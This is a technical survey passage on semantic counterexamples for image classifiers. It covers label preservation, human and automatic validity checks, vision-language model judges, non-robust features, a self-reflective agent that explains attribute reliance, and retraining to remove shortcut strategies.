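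An image's realism affects how much a classifier's error matters, but doesn't determine whether the classifier made an error. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) ties a test's relevance to how likely the scene is in the real world, and uses LPIPS, a distance between two images computed from a neural network's internal features, as a proxy for naturalness. The proxy is rough, since a real photograph of the same bus in heavy snow could be far from the seed image. Human judgement of realism isn't dependable either. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites studies in which people did only slightly better than chance at spotting generated content, though *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports that many diffusion images still contain flaws that people can identify.

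### Why a pixel limit protects the label

Under a max-norm limit of 4/255, a person who looks at the changed picture still sees the seed image. This is true of every picture in the norm ball, so nobody has to inspect them one by one.

Each semantic manipulation needs its own argument that the true label stays the same. A hue shift can change a pixel value by 178 steps in an image that still shows a truck, while one short pen stroke can close the lower loop of a 5 and make it a 6. Rotating an image by 180 degrees preserves the label of a bus but turns a 6 into a 9. The range of θ that preserves the label therefore depends on the manipulation and often on the class.

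The search also favors invalid images, because it lowers the score of the correct class, and with a good classifier, the surest way to do that is to draw something that belongs to another class. In a hypothetical example, a tester makes 1,000 edits, and 30 of them make the original label wrong. The classifier correctly gives a new answer on 27 of those 30. If it also errs on 20% of the 970 intact images, the tester collects 194 true errors and 27 false ones, so 12% of the finds are false. If it errs on only 2%, the same edits produce about 19 true errors and 27 false ones, so 59% of the finds are false. Riccio and Tonella report a matching result from an earlier study of theirs, in which misclassified images were more likely to be invalid when the classifier under test was good.

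Even when few edits are spoiled, they can therefore make up a much larger share of the misclassified images. *DILLEMA* (2025), which edits photographs with language and diffusion models, reports that people found one image that had lost its label in a random sample of 300 edited ImageNet images. If a classifier erred on 2% of the other 299, it would make about six true errors. If it also gave the spoiled image a label other than the original, one of the seven apparent counterexamples would be false.

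### Five generators and 220 assessors

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on MNIST digits, house numbers cropped from street photographs, and ImageNet. Each generator produced 100 misclassified images for each digit task it could handle and 20 for ImageNet. The researchers then asked 220 people on a crowdsourcing site what the pictures showed. For digits, the answers were the ten digits and "not a digit". For ImageNet, they were the expected class, the class the network predicted, another object, or no object. Two people judged each image, and the researchers dropped it if the two disagreed about whether it was valid. Every survey contained an obvious picture to catch people who were clicking at random.

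The first number in each table cell is the percentage of images that people found valid. The second is the percentage of those valid images that kept the seed's label.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels: brightness, patches, squares | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels: added noise | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
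| SINVAD | A generator's latent vector | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Values inside a generator | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Curves that outline the digit | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

All of SINVAD's MNIST images were valid, but 42% showed a different digit from the seed. On house numbers, 90% of its images were valid, but 91% of those showed a different digit from the seed, leaving about six true counterexamples. A validity check alone would have accepted nearly all of the images from both datasets.

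Riccio and Tonella suspect that SINVAD did badly because it lets the generator's internal values leave the range seen in training. Dunn and colleagues' method, Feature Perturbations, keeps them within that range.

Although DLFuzz works on pixels, it preserved only half of the labels on house numbers, compared with almost all of them on MNIST. The pixel-level tools in the study either had no limit on the total change or limited only each step, so small changes could add up. For example, thirty steps of 4/255 in the same direction move a pixel by 120 brightness levels. A limit on the total change protects the label, and a pixel-level tool without one can change it. House numbers are also small and blurry, with other digits close by, so some may have been hard to read before DLFuzz changed them. The two assessors agreed on only 68% to 76% of the house-number pictures, depending on the tool.

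The ImageNet percentages are based on very few images. SINVAD's 83% is five out of six, because the assessors agreed on only ten of its images and found four of those invalid. Feature Perturbations scored twenty out of twenty, which a method with a true rate of 86% would still achieve about one time in twenty. Each task also used seeds from only one class, 5 for the digits and pizza for ImageNet. Changing a few strokes can turn a 5 into a 6 or a 3, but it's less obvious what a pizza would turn into.

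### Correcting the error counts

Maryam and colleagues used the same kind of survey, with 364 people, to check the images from their genetic search. Their results also include a second ImageNet class, teddy bears. If a search finds $N$ misclassified images, a share $v$ is valid, and a share $\ell$ of the valid ones keep their label, then the number of true counterexamples is

$$N_{\text{true}} = N \cdot v \cdot \ell.$$

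For pizzas from the diffusion model with the small initial step, the search found 71 errors. People judged 70 of these pictures valid, and 65 of the 70 still showed a pizza, so 92% of the reported errors were true counterexamples. For teddy bears from the GAN, the search found 85 errors. People judged 63 of these pictures valid, and 23 of the 63 still showed a teddy bear, so only 27% of the reported errors were true counterexamples.

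| Task and generator | Step | Misclassified | And valid | And label kept | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza, diffusion | Small | 71 | 70 | 65 | 92% |
| Pizza, GAN | Small | 87 | 77 | 36 | 41% |
| Teddy bear, diffusion | Small | 86 | 79 | 39 | 45% |
| Teddy bear, GAN | Small | 85 | 63 | 23 | 27% |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion | Large | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| MNIST digits, VAE | Large | 99 | 73 | 36 | 36% |
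| House numbers, diffusion | Large | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |

The correction can reverse a ranking. On pizzas, the GAN yielded more errors than the diffusion model before the correction (87 to 71) but fewer after it (36 to 65). On house numbers, the diffusion search succeeded with all 95 seeds, but four of the resulting pictures were true counterexamples.

The corrected counts may be a little too low, because an image can't count as valid if the two assessors disagreed about its validity, yet it stays in the total. The survey also covered only the misclassified images, and the GAN and diffusion seeds were synthetic. Some of the GAN's "teddy bears" may never have looked like teddy bears to a person, in which case their labels were already wrong before the search began.

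Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps make images less likely to keep their original labels. With the diffusion model, increasing the step size raised the share of misclassified images that were true counterexamples from 37% to 43% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 23% to 4% on house numbers.

### Setting limits in advance

The easiest remedy is to keep the search away from settings that change the label. If θ is an angle or a fog density, an expert can look at examples and choose a range, as Jain and colleagues did for their 3D objects. The same range has to suit every seed image, which is difficult because a photograph taken at dusk can be darkened less than one taken at noon before its label changes.

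Ghobari and colleagues show that adding ordinary weather to a photograph can make it invalid. Their industrial partner, SmartInside AI, inspects power equipment and wanted to adapt 847 Korean photographs to the Canadian climate. An image editor added light, moderate or heavy rain, fog or snow to each one. Only 54.2% of the resulting pictures in the final dataset were valid. Some had lost parts of the equipment, and others had gained objects or giant snowflakes that made no sense. Asking an editor for "moderate snow" therefore doesn't guarantee a valid image.

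Limits that preserve the correct label under each manipulation alone may also fail when manipulations are combined. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests visual question-answering models by changing both the image and the wording of the question. Among the combined changes that made a model's answer differ from the expected one, 8.3% had changed the correct answer, even though each change alone had preserved it. Similarly, a sign that is readable in fog or in darkness may be unreadable when it is both foggy and dark.

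For a generator, the equivalent of a range is a restriction on the latent space. Maryam and colleagues clamped every latent number to the range seen in training, and the losses in their table happened despite that limit. Merabishvili and colleagues used truncation, which pulls latent codes toward the average and seems to help somewhat. When they blended digits, people accepted 11 of 25 pictures without truncation and 20 of 25 with ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10 the number rose from 13 to 17. All of these pictures had passed an automatic screening for similarity and classifier confidence, yet people rejected 20% to 56% of the digits, depending on the setting.

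### Automatic validators

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, filter test images with a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same data as the classifier. A VAE can reconstruct an image accurately only if its training data included similar ones, so the filter rejects an image as invalid if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. Dola and colleagues found that three existing test tools produced many invalid images, which inflated the usual measures of how thoroughly a test suite exercises a network.

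Riccio and Tonella compared this validator and a similar one, SelfOracle, with their human assessors. Agreement averaged 78% but varied widely. Of DeepXplore's MNIST images, SelfOracle rejected 60 of the 75 that people accepted and accepted all 18 that people rejected. Real MNIST digits have a black background, so a slightly grey background is unlike the VAE's training data, though people hardly notice it.

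On ImageNet, both validators accepted all 70 images on which the assessors agreed, including the six that the assessors had rejected. Four of those six came from SINVAD and were patchworks of unrelated parts. ImageNet is so varied that a VAE trained on it learns to rebuild almost any edge or texture, whether or not the parts form an object. The validators' accuracy on ImageNet looks good only because most of the images were valid.

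Newer validators learn from human labels. In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) trained image networks on pictures that people had marked as valid or invalid. Their validator matched human judgments more often than six others, including some based on multimodal language models, and was up to 14% more accurate than the strongest competitor. However, it checks only validity, so it should accept a 5 that has been changed into a well-drawn 6.

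### Human review

Asking people which class they see checks both validity and label preservation. *XMutant* (2025) does this for digits and also runs SelfOracle. Crowd workers can't answer every question, though. In the power-line study, trained labellers could spot a distorted picture, but only the company's experts could tell whether a cracked insulator was still cracked after the edit.

Ghobari and colleagues reduce the labelling work by asking people only about doubtful cases. Their program computes 13 measures of how the edited picture differs from the original, and a small classifier uses these to predict whether the edit is valid. If the classifier's confidence is too low, a person decides, and the program retrains the classifier on the answer. On the power-line images, this gave 96% accuracy with people labelling 19.5% of the pictures. On CIFAR-10 images, people had to label 48.8%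 to reach the same accuracy.

Those accuracies include the pictures that people labelled, and the experiment counts those labels as correct. All the errors are therefore in the remaining pictures, where the error rate is about 5% for the power lines and 8% for CIFAR-10. The figures also come from the best of 720 configurations, so a new user should expect somewhat worse results.

### Vision-language models as judges

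A vision-language model can compare the seed image with the changed one and answer in words, so it can check the label as well as validity. VLTest, which changes both images and questions, has the most careful procedure among the recent tests. Its judge, Llama-4-Maverick, first receives the seed, the correct answer and the changed input, and checks whether the answer still holds. This call omits the tested model's reply so that the reply can't influence the judgment. In a separate call, the judge checks whether the reply was wrong.

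The judge confirmed 81.7% of 148,314 apparent failures. In most of the others, the correct answer had changed. Nine graduate students then checked samples of the confirmed failures. VLTest's image-only changes are the closest match to testing a classifier, and for these the students agreed with the judge on 87.5% to 92.5% of the failures they checked, depending on the task. Each figure comes from at most 40 failures, so the true rates could be several points higher or lower. If the judge is right about 90% of the time, a list of 1,000 confirmed failures would contain about 100 mistakes, including cases where the judge missed that the correct answer had changed.

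Duan and colleagues also found that encoding a seed image and decoding it again, with no other manipulation, changed the correct answer for 2% to 6% of seeds. Among the seeds that remained usable, it changed the model's output for 4% to 9%. They therefore compare every manipulated image with the decoded seed instead of the original photograph. The same control would suit any search that uses an encoder.

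How a tester asks a model about an image also affects how often its answers match people's. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, the automatic evaluation agreed with people on 95.3% of 365 questions about generated pictures. But on 117 questions that called for supporting evidence, a model that answered directly agreed with people on only 68.4%. Grounding the answers in evidence from the picture raised agreement to 91.5%.

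Adding more judges may not help, because they can share the same mistakes. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked three models and a group of people to compare the values that pictures express, a much vaguer task than naming an object. The models agreed with each other in 74% of comparisons, and the people in 54%. The best model's agreement with the human majority had a Cohen's kappa of 0.30 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), while the majority vote of all three models had a kappa of 0.15.

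A judge that resembles the classifier under test may make the same mistakes. If both mistake a stingray in open water for a shark, the judge will mark the label as changed and discard a true counterexample. Duan and colleagues chose a judge from outside the model families they tested, which lowers this risk but can't remove it.

A search for low margins tends to produce ambiguous images, which are the hardest for a judge. *Do Vision-Language Models See Dwarf Galaxies the Way We Do?* (2026) compared a model with human volunteers who sorted telescope images into dwarf galaxies and junk. The model matched the overall proportions well, but agreed with the volunteers less often on images that had split their votes. Its scores were also a poor guide to which images needed a second look, since images with the same score had received very different shares of the volunteers' votes.

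## Why a semantic counterexample is easier to interpret than a pixel-level one

Suppose one engineer learns that a classifier mislabels a bus when there is snow behind it, and another learns that it mislabels the same bus after tiny changes to 150,528 pixel values. The snow seems much more informative. The claim that it is easier to interpret rests on four premises:

1. A person can put the difference from the seed image into words.
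2. That difference caused the error, and not some side effect of the edit.
3. The same change causes errors on other images.
4. Someone who knows about the change can predict or repair the classifier better.

A counterexample can meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, "snow behind the bus" may describe the picture accurately even if the classifier failed because the image editor blurred the wheels.

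### Putting the difference into words

When a tester turns an object or thickens the fog, θ already describes the change. Searches over unnamed latent directions or mesh points don't provide such a description. One way to check a description is to give only the words to a second person, have them make a new picture, and see whether the classifier fails again. "A bus in the snow" could pass this test. A pixel-level change can't be tested this way because the only adequate description of it is the list of numbers.

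Pixel changes that look meaningless to a person may still carry information that the classifier uses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) took ordinary training images, picked a different class for each, and used a pixel-level attack to make a standard network predict that class. They then labelled each altered image with its new class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled throughout. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

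| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine broad ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% and 11%. The last row is the most striking because every dog in that version got the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs look like would get real dogs wrong. The correct answers must have come from the pixel changes, so those changes contain patterns that also occur in real cats.

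Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns *non-robust features*. In a task with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature $f$ is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second, so it helps on ordinary photographs and an attacker can turn it around.

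Pixel-level counterexamples can therefore carry real information about what the classifier has learned, though not all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues mention that another researcher constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn to classify real images. Even when a counterexample does carry information, a person can't interpret it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to humans.

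People may be able to interpret pixel-level counterexamples to some extent. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people picked the label that a computer would give to an adversarial image, and did well above chance on most of the images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are small patterns entangled with visible ones, which would make them easier to interpret than the pixel changes look. Still, an engineer needs to say what changed in the picture, which is much harder than picking the right label from a short list.

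The experiment with mislabelled images also complicates the interpretation of semantic counterexamples. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a classifier relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. For example, "it fails in snow" might correctly predict when a classifier fails, even if the classifier depends on a faint texture in the road surface that snow happens to cover. That may be enough for deciding where to drive, but it doesn't explain how the classifier works, so it may not be enough for repairing it.

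### Pixel-level search on adversarially trained networks

Pixel-level search sometimes produces recognisable features instead of noise. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) ran projected gradient descent on ordinary networks and on networks trained against pixel-level attacks. For the ordinary networks, the results looked like grainy versions of the seed image. For the defended ones, the search added recognisable features of another class, often so clearly that a person would think the image belonged to that class. The gradients also looked like noise in the ordinary networks, but followed edges and other visible structure in the defended ones.

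Other defences have the same effect. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found it with randomized smoothing, another way to make a classifier robust. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses the effect by training a classifier adversarially so that its gradients push an image toward visible features of the desired class.

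Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simple case that helps explain this. The two classes have means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$, and each has covariance $\Sigma$. The best ordinary classifier labels an input $x$ by the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$, and the gradient of that score is $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$.

Suppose an image consists of two measurements. The amount of yellow averages +1 in buses and −1 in trucks, with a variance of 1. A faint texture averages +0.1 in buses and −0.1 in trucks, with a variance of 0.01. Both separate the classes equally well, because each average is one standard deviation from zero. But the gradient of the classifier's score is (1/1, 0.1/0.01) = (1, 10), so a unit of texture counts ten times as much as a unit of yellow. For a typical bus at (1, 0.1), the smallest $\ell_2$ change that brings the score to zero moves it to about (0.98, −0.10), which reverses the texture and hardly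 changes the yellow.

In this analysis, adversarial training replaces Σ with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac12\Sigma + \tfrac1\lambda I + \sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma + \tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where λ shrinks as the attacks used in training get stronger. Setting λ = 1 for illustration gives a gradient of about (0.38, 0.09). The smallest change now leads to (0.03, −0.13), so the search has to remove nearly all of the yellow. A person would certainly see that. They would also hesitate over the label, since 0.03 is almost exactly halfway between a bus and a truck.

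The real images have the same problem. To get clearly visible changes, Tsipras and colleagues set the search's max-norm limit at eight times that of the training attacks on CIFAR-10 and fifty times on ImageNet, where each value could change by about 64 of the 255 brightness steps. They acknowledge that changes this large can change an image's true class. A limit small enough to keep the label correct would make any meaningful pattern very hard to see.

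The claim that these changes match human perception also rests on few measurements. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that the evidence is mostly visualisations. Even so, the visualisations show that interpretability depends on the classifier as well as on the search space, because the same pixel-level search produces noise for one network and feathers or a snout for another.

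### Counterexamples and counterfactual explanations

A picture in which a defended network's dog has turned into a convincing cat is not a counterexample, because "cat" is now the right answer. It may still be a good *counterfactual explanation*, which Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, define as the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction to a chosen output. Such a method typically minimises

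$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(F(x'), y') + D(x', x),$$

where the first term measures how far the prediction is from the chosen label $y'$ and $D$ is the distance from the original image. The image should also stay realistic.

A counterexample must keep the correct label the same, whereas a counterfactual explanation may change it. For example, an image in which a bus has become a truck explains why a classifier called the original picture a bus. It shows which parts of the picture matter, but not that anything is wrong with the classifier. If the classifier's label changes when only the sky changes, the edited image is also a counterexample.

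The formula doesn't require the change to be meaningful, and a small pixel-level attack satisfies it very well. Oueslati and colleagues therefore warn that a search for explanations can produce an ordinary adversarial attack instead. Generative models make this less likely, but they have side effects.

### Did the named change cause the error?

An editor that adds snow to a street may also smooth the paint on the bus and turn the sky grey. These changes are *entangled* if the editor can't make one without the others. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) gives the example of a hair colour edit that also changes the eyebrows. A generator can also leave artefacts unrelated to the request. Bender and Morik suspect that their own method loses fine detail when it encodes and rebuilds a picture.

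Besides the unedited pass through the generator, two controls help separate the effect of the snow from everything else. The tester can increase the snow in steps while holding the other settings fixed, and can repeat the edit with a different editor. The table gives invented margins for two buses.

| Picture | Bus A | Bus B |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Regenerated without an edit | 1.8 | 0.2 |
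| Light snow | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Medium snow | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Heavy snow | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Heavy snow, second editor | −0.4 | 1.5 |

For bus A, the margin falls steadily as the snow gets heavier, and a second editor produces the same error. For bus B, nearly all of the drop happens before any snow appears, and the second editor's snow has little effect. Both searches would return a misclassified bus in heavy snow, but only bus A is evidence that snow causes the error. Cases like bus B occur, since encoding and decoding alone changed some model outputs in the VLTest study.

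Even for bus A, the snow may not be what caused the error. If the sky gets greyer as the snow gets heavier, the sweep can't separate their effects, and a second editor trained on similar photographs may have learned the same association. The tester would need to change only the sky, or add snow under a blue sky.

Bender and Morik use an automatic check for hidden pixel noise. They train a second classifier $O$ from scratch to imitate the decisions of the first one, $F$, and count how many of $N$ edited images $\tilde{x}_i$ make both of them answer with the target label $y_t$:

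$$\mathrm{NAFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big(F(\tilde{x}_i) = y_t \ \text{and}\ O(\tilde{x}_i) = y_t\big).$$

The idea is that noise tailored to the weights of $F$ shouldn't fool a second classifier $O$ with different weights. For a classifier of hair colour, the share of edits that fooled $O$ ranged from 12% to 92% across five ways of generating the images. A low share is hard to interpret, because the total includes edits that didn't fool $F$.

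A high rate isn't conclusive either, because an edit could fool both classifiers through a pattern that nobody can see. Pixel-level attacks often transfer between networks, and Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the networks learning similar non-robust features. When they trained five architectures on their apparently mislabelled images, the architectures that learned the most were also the ones that the original attacks fooled most often.

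### An agent that tests its own explanations

When the true cause is known in advance, we can measure how well a method finds it. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 recognition models with known weaknesses of 18 types. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that checks for an attribute. A bird model might give its full score to birds on a beach and a lower score to birds anywhere else.

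The agent runs on a multimodal language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and works in rounds:

1. It proposes attributes that might affect the score, such as the background.
2. It writes code to test them, using tools that generate pictures, edit them and retrieve the real photographs with the highest scores.
3. When it settles on an explanation, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for ten pictures that should score high and ten that should score low.
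4. If the average scores of the two groups are too close together, the agent receives the results and starts again.

It may use up to ten rounds and usually stops after two to four.

Li and colleagues measured how often an explanation correctly predicted whether a new picture would score high or low. The agent's explanations became more accurate over the rounds, ending up more accurate than those from three methods without self-reflection and close to the accuracy of the true description. In a second test, GPT-4 compared explanations with the true description and preferred the agent's to each alternative's 59% to 62% of the time, a modest advantage given that 50% would be a tie.

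The agent had trouble with models with two weaknesses. When a model required both attributes, such as a wooden bench on a beach, the agent identified both in four out of five cases. When either attribute was enough, it identified both in only one out of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. For a model that responded to benches that were either wooden or on a beach, the agent's explanation, "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", was easy to read but wrong. The agent also did worse when the weakness went against common associations, such as a tie detector biased toward women.

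Li and colleagues ran two further tests involving the image generator. In the first, they replaced half of the agent's prompts with empty text, so that the pictures were irrelevant, and the agent detected the problem in 80% of the corrupted trials. In the second, the agent examined a tie detector that relied on men, using a generator altered to turn "a person" into a man in a set share of the pictures, from none to all. The agent found the reliance every time but needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men. This is a very simple form of entanglement, because if every tie appears with a man, the agent can't tell from the pictures whether the detector relies on the man.

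A short phrase can describe each of the built-in weaknesses, because the attribute network itself works from a phrase or a category such as age. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a real classifier's errors can be described this way. Li and colleagues also tested the agent on two real models and then checked its explanations on real photographs. Those explanations were that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

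| Average score with / without the attribute | Generated pictures | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher in a classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian at a crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The effect on teachers shrank by more than half on real photographs, while the effect on pedestrians doubled. Real photographs with and without a crosswalk differ in other ways, such as how far away the people are, so the pedestrian result may overstate the effect of the crosswalk itself.

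### From one failure to a rule

A change that clearly affects a classifier's output in one image may not have the same effect in others. For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues created pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. Only the position of the legs defines the class, but the researchers also made colour and block shape correlate with it. They trained a network on the pictures and then changed one property at a time. The last column, R², shows how much of the change in the network's score a straight line can explain. It is near 1 if changing the property moves the score in a consistent direction and near 0 if it doesn't.

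| Property changed | Labels that changed | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.933 |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.751 |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.307 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.000 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.006 |

Changing only the background flipped the label of about one picture in 38. Each of these pairs contains an error with a known cause that anyone can describe. But a redder background was as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so an engineer would be wrong to conclude that the network associates red backgrounds with Stretchy. Colour did have a consistent effect, and it takes more than one counterexample to distinguish a consistent effect from an inconsistent one.

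In *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) summarised many detector failures as rules. They tested SqueezeDet, the car detector that Jain and colleagues also used, on scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A short program in Scenic, a language for describing scenes, set the permitted ranges for the weather, the time of day and the model, colour and position of each car. They rendered 950 scenes for each of four traffic situations and recorded whether the detector succeeded. They then used standard rule-learning methods to look for combinations of settings associated with failure. Finally, they added the resulting conditions to the program, rendered 500 new scenes and measured the failure rate again.

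| Situation | Failures before | Failures under the best rule | Conditions in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car sticking out over a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | Within 8.84 metres; one car model; a limit on position |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | After 7:30; all weather but "neutral"; nearest car within 11.3 metres |
| Three cars merging, with the sun ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | Before 8:00; "neutral" weather; limits on one car's direction and another's colour |
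| Sudden lane change with oncoming traffic | 10.4% | 57.3% | Three particular car models; three colour ranges |

The rule for the traffic island is useful and surprising, because one would expect a detector to do better on nearby cars. The rule for merging cars fits the low morning sun that the researchers had placed ahead of the camera. The last rule is just as readable, but an engineer would probably learn little from its three car models and three colour ranges. The rule for the junction was weak, and Kim and colleagues suspect this was because the game added pedestrians, which they couldn't control and which the detector often mistook for cars.

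These percentages are somewhat optimistic, since each comes from whichever of four rule-learning methods scored best on the new scenes. For the merging cars, the other three methods reached only 37% to 51%. The rules also missed most of the failures. On a separate test set, the rules covered so few of the detector's errors that Kim and colleagues tested them on newly rendered scenes instead. They also kept the camera fixed in each situation, so a rule may not apply a few streets away.

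The rule gives engineers a way to look for the failure outside the laboratory, because they can search driving records for large cars at close range. A fixed pattern of pixel noise can recur across images too, but searching the records for it would be pointless unless someone had added it.

### Do people understand the classifier better?

Sixt and colleagues used their block animals to test whether counterfactual images help people. They randomly assigned 240 participants to three groups and analysed 192 after excluding those who had misunderstood the task or given copied answers. One group saw rows of counterfactual images, in which an animal gradually changed until the network's answer flipped. Another saw a grid of 50 pictures, sorted by the network's score. The third saw highlighted image regions that an algorithm had grouped into "concepts". Everyone then judged whether each of five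 properties was relevant to the network.

| Correct answers | Sorted grid | Counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|
| All five properties | 80.8% | 84.5% |
| Position of the legs | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour of the animal | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Background colour | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Shape of the blocks | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Posture | 70.4% | 71.0% |

The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactual images was not statistically significant (p = 0.441). The concept group got 32.2% right, which is worse than guessing.

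The average combines two opposite effects. Counterfactual images made the colour bias, which people most often missed with the grid, much easier to find. But they also led more people to believe that the background mattered. When the generator changed the animal, it also shifted the background slightly, by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour. Twenty-one participants mentioned seeing the shift, and twelve of them wrongly concluded from it that the background was relevant.

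In this study's pictures, the legs move and the correct answer changes with them, so the pictures are not counterexamples. Counterexamples that changed only the colour might have made the bias more obvious, but they might also have made an accidental change in the background more convincing.

### Repairing a shortcut

A classifier has learned a *shortcut* if it relies on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer. Researchers also call this a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's body language. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, try to remove such shortcuts in a loop:

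1. A generator changes a training image until the classifier gives a different answer.
2. A teacher compares the two pictures and decides whether the feature that defines the class has really changed.
3. If it hasn't, the new picture goes into the training set with its original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the larger set.

In step 3, the picture is a semantic counterexample in the sense used here, although Bender and colleagues call it a false counterfactual.

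The most realistic example comes from a toxicity test on rats, in which a classifier distinguishes primordial ovarian follicles from growing ones. The two types differ in the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are also usually larger. Of 1,507 images, 776 show small primordial follicles and 459 show large growing ones, so a classifier that used only size would be right 82% of the time. Before the repair, the generator could change the classifier's answer by changing the follicle's size, but afterwards it had to change the cells.

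To expose shortcuts, the researchers measured accuracy for each combination of class and shortcut, then averaged the results. A follicle classifier that used only size would score 50% on this measure.

| Task (and shortcut) | Original | Best other method | Retraining with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling (copyright tag) | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
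| Blond hair (gender) | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer cells (hospital) | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles (size) | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

These results are weaker evidence about human teachers than they seem, because the teacher in the main experiments was another neural network, trained on data without the artificial shortcut. A real developer wouldn't normally have such a network, and anyone who did could use it instead of the classifier. Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher only on the squares, with a weaker shortcut. The human also improved the classifier, though less than the network did. With a teacher that answered at random, the classifier did no better than guessing, so the extra images alone don't explain the gain.

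Image quality also mattered. With one of the older generators, accuracy on the squares stayed at 51.1%, compared with 94.5% for the generator the researchers chose. Another obstacle is that someone has to judge thousands of pairs. The later system by Bender and Morik groups similar edits so that a person can judge a whole group at once. It reached 91.9% on the squares and 78.3% on blond hair.

Successful repair is not in itself evidence that a counterexample is interpretable. Adversarial training makes networks more robust with pixel-level counterexamples that nobody has to look at. The human teacher only had to see whether the small square had changed, not work out that the classifier was using the background. A better test of understanding is whether someone who has studied a few counterexamples can predict what the classifier will do next.

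### A comparison that is still missing

None of the studies discussed here compares how well two groups of people understand a classifier when one group sees pixel-level counterexamples and the other sees semantic ones. Semantic counterexamples are clearly easier to describe, but there is only indirect evidence that the descriptions help people understand the classifier.

The block animals would suit such an experiment because the researchers know what the network relies on. One group could see animals that the network mislabels after a small pixel-level attack, and another could see animals that it mislabels after their colour changes but their legs stay in place. Both groups would then predict the network's answers for new animals. Sixt and colleagues avoided this demanding task because participants in an earlier study had done poorly at it. The experiment should also include a group that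 sees only the sorted grid, because showing that semantic counterexamples beat pixel noise would be of little use if fifty ordinary pictures did just as well.

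## How counterexamples support a safety case for a vision system

One semantic counterexample with a checked label shows that the classifier fails the requirement to be right at every setting in Θ. Further testing of that version cannot change this result. But an engineer deciding whether the system may go on the road also needs to know how often the failure will happen, how much harm it would do and what causes it, and a single counterexample is not enough to establish any of these.

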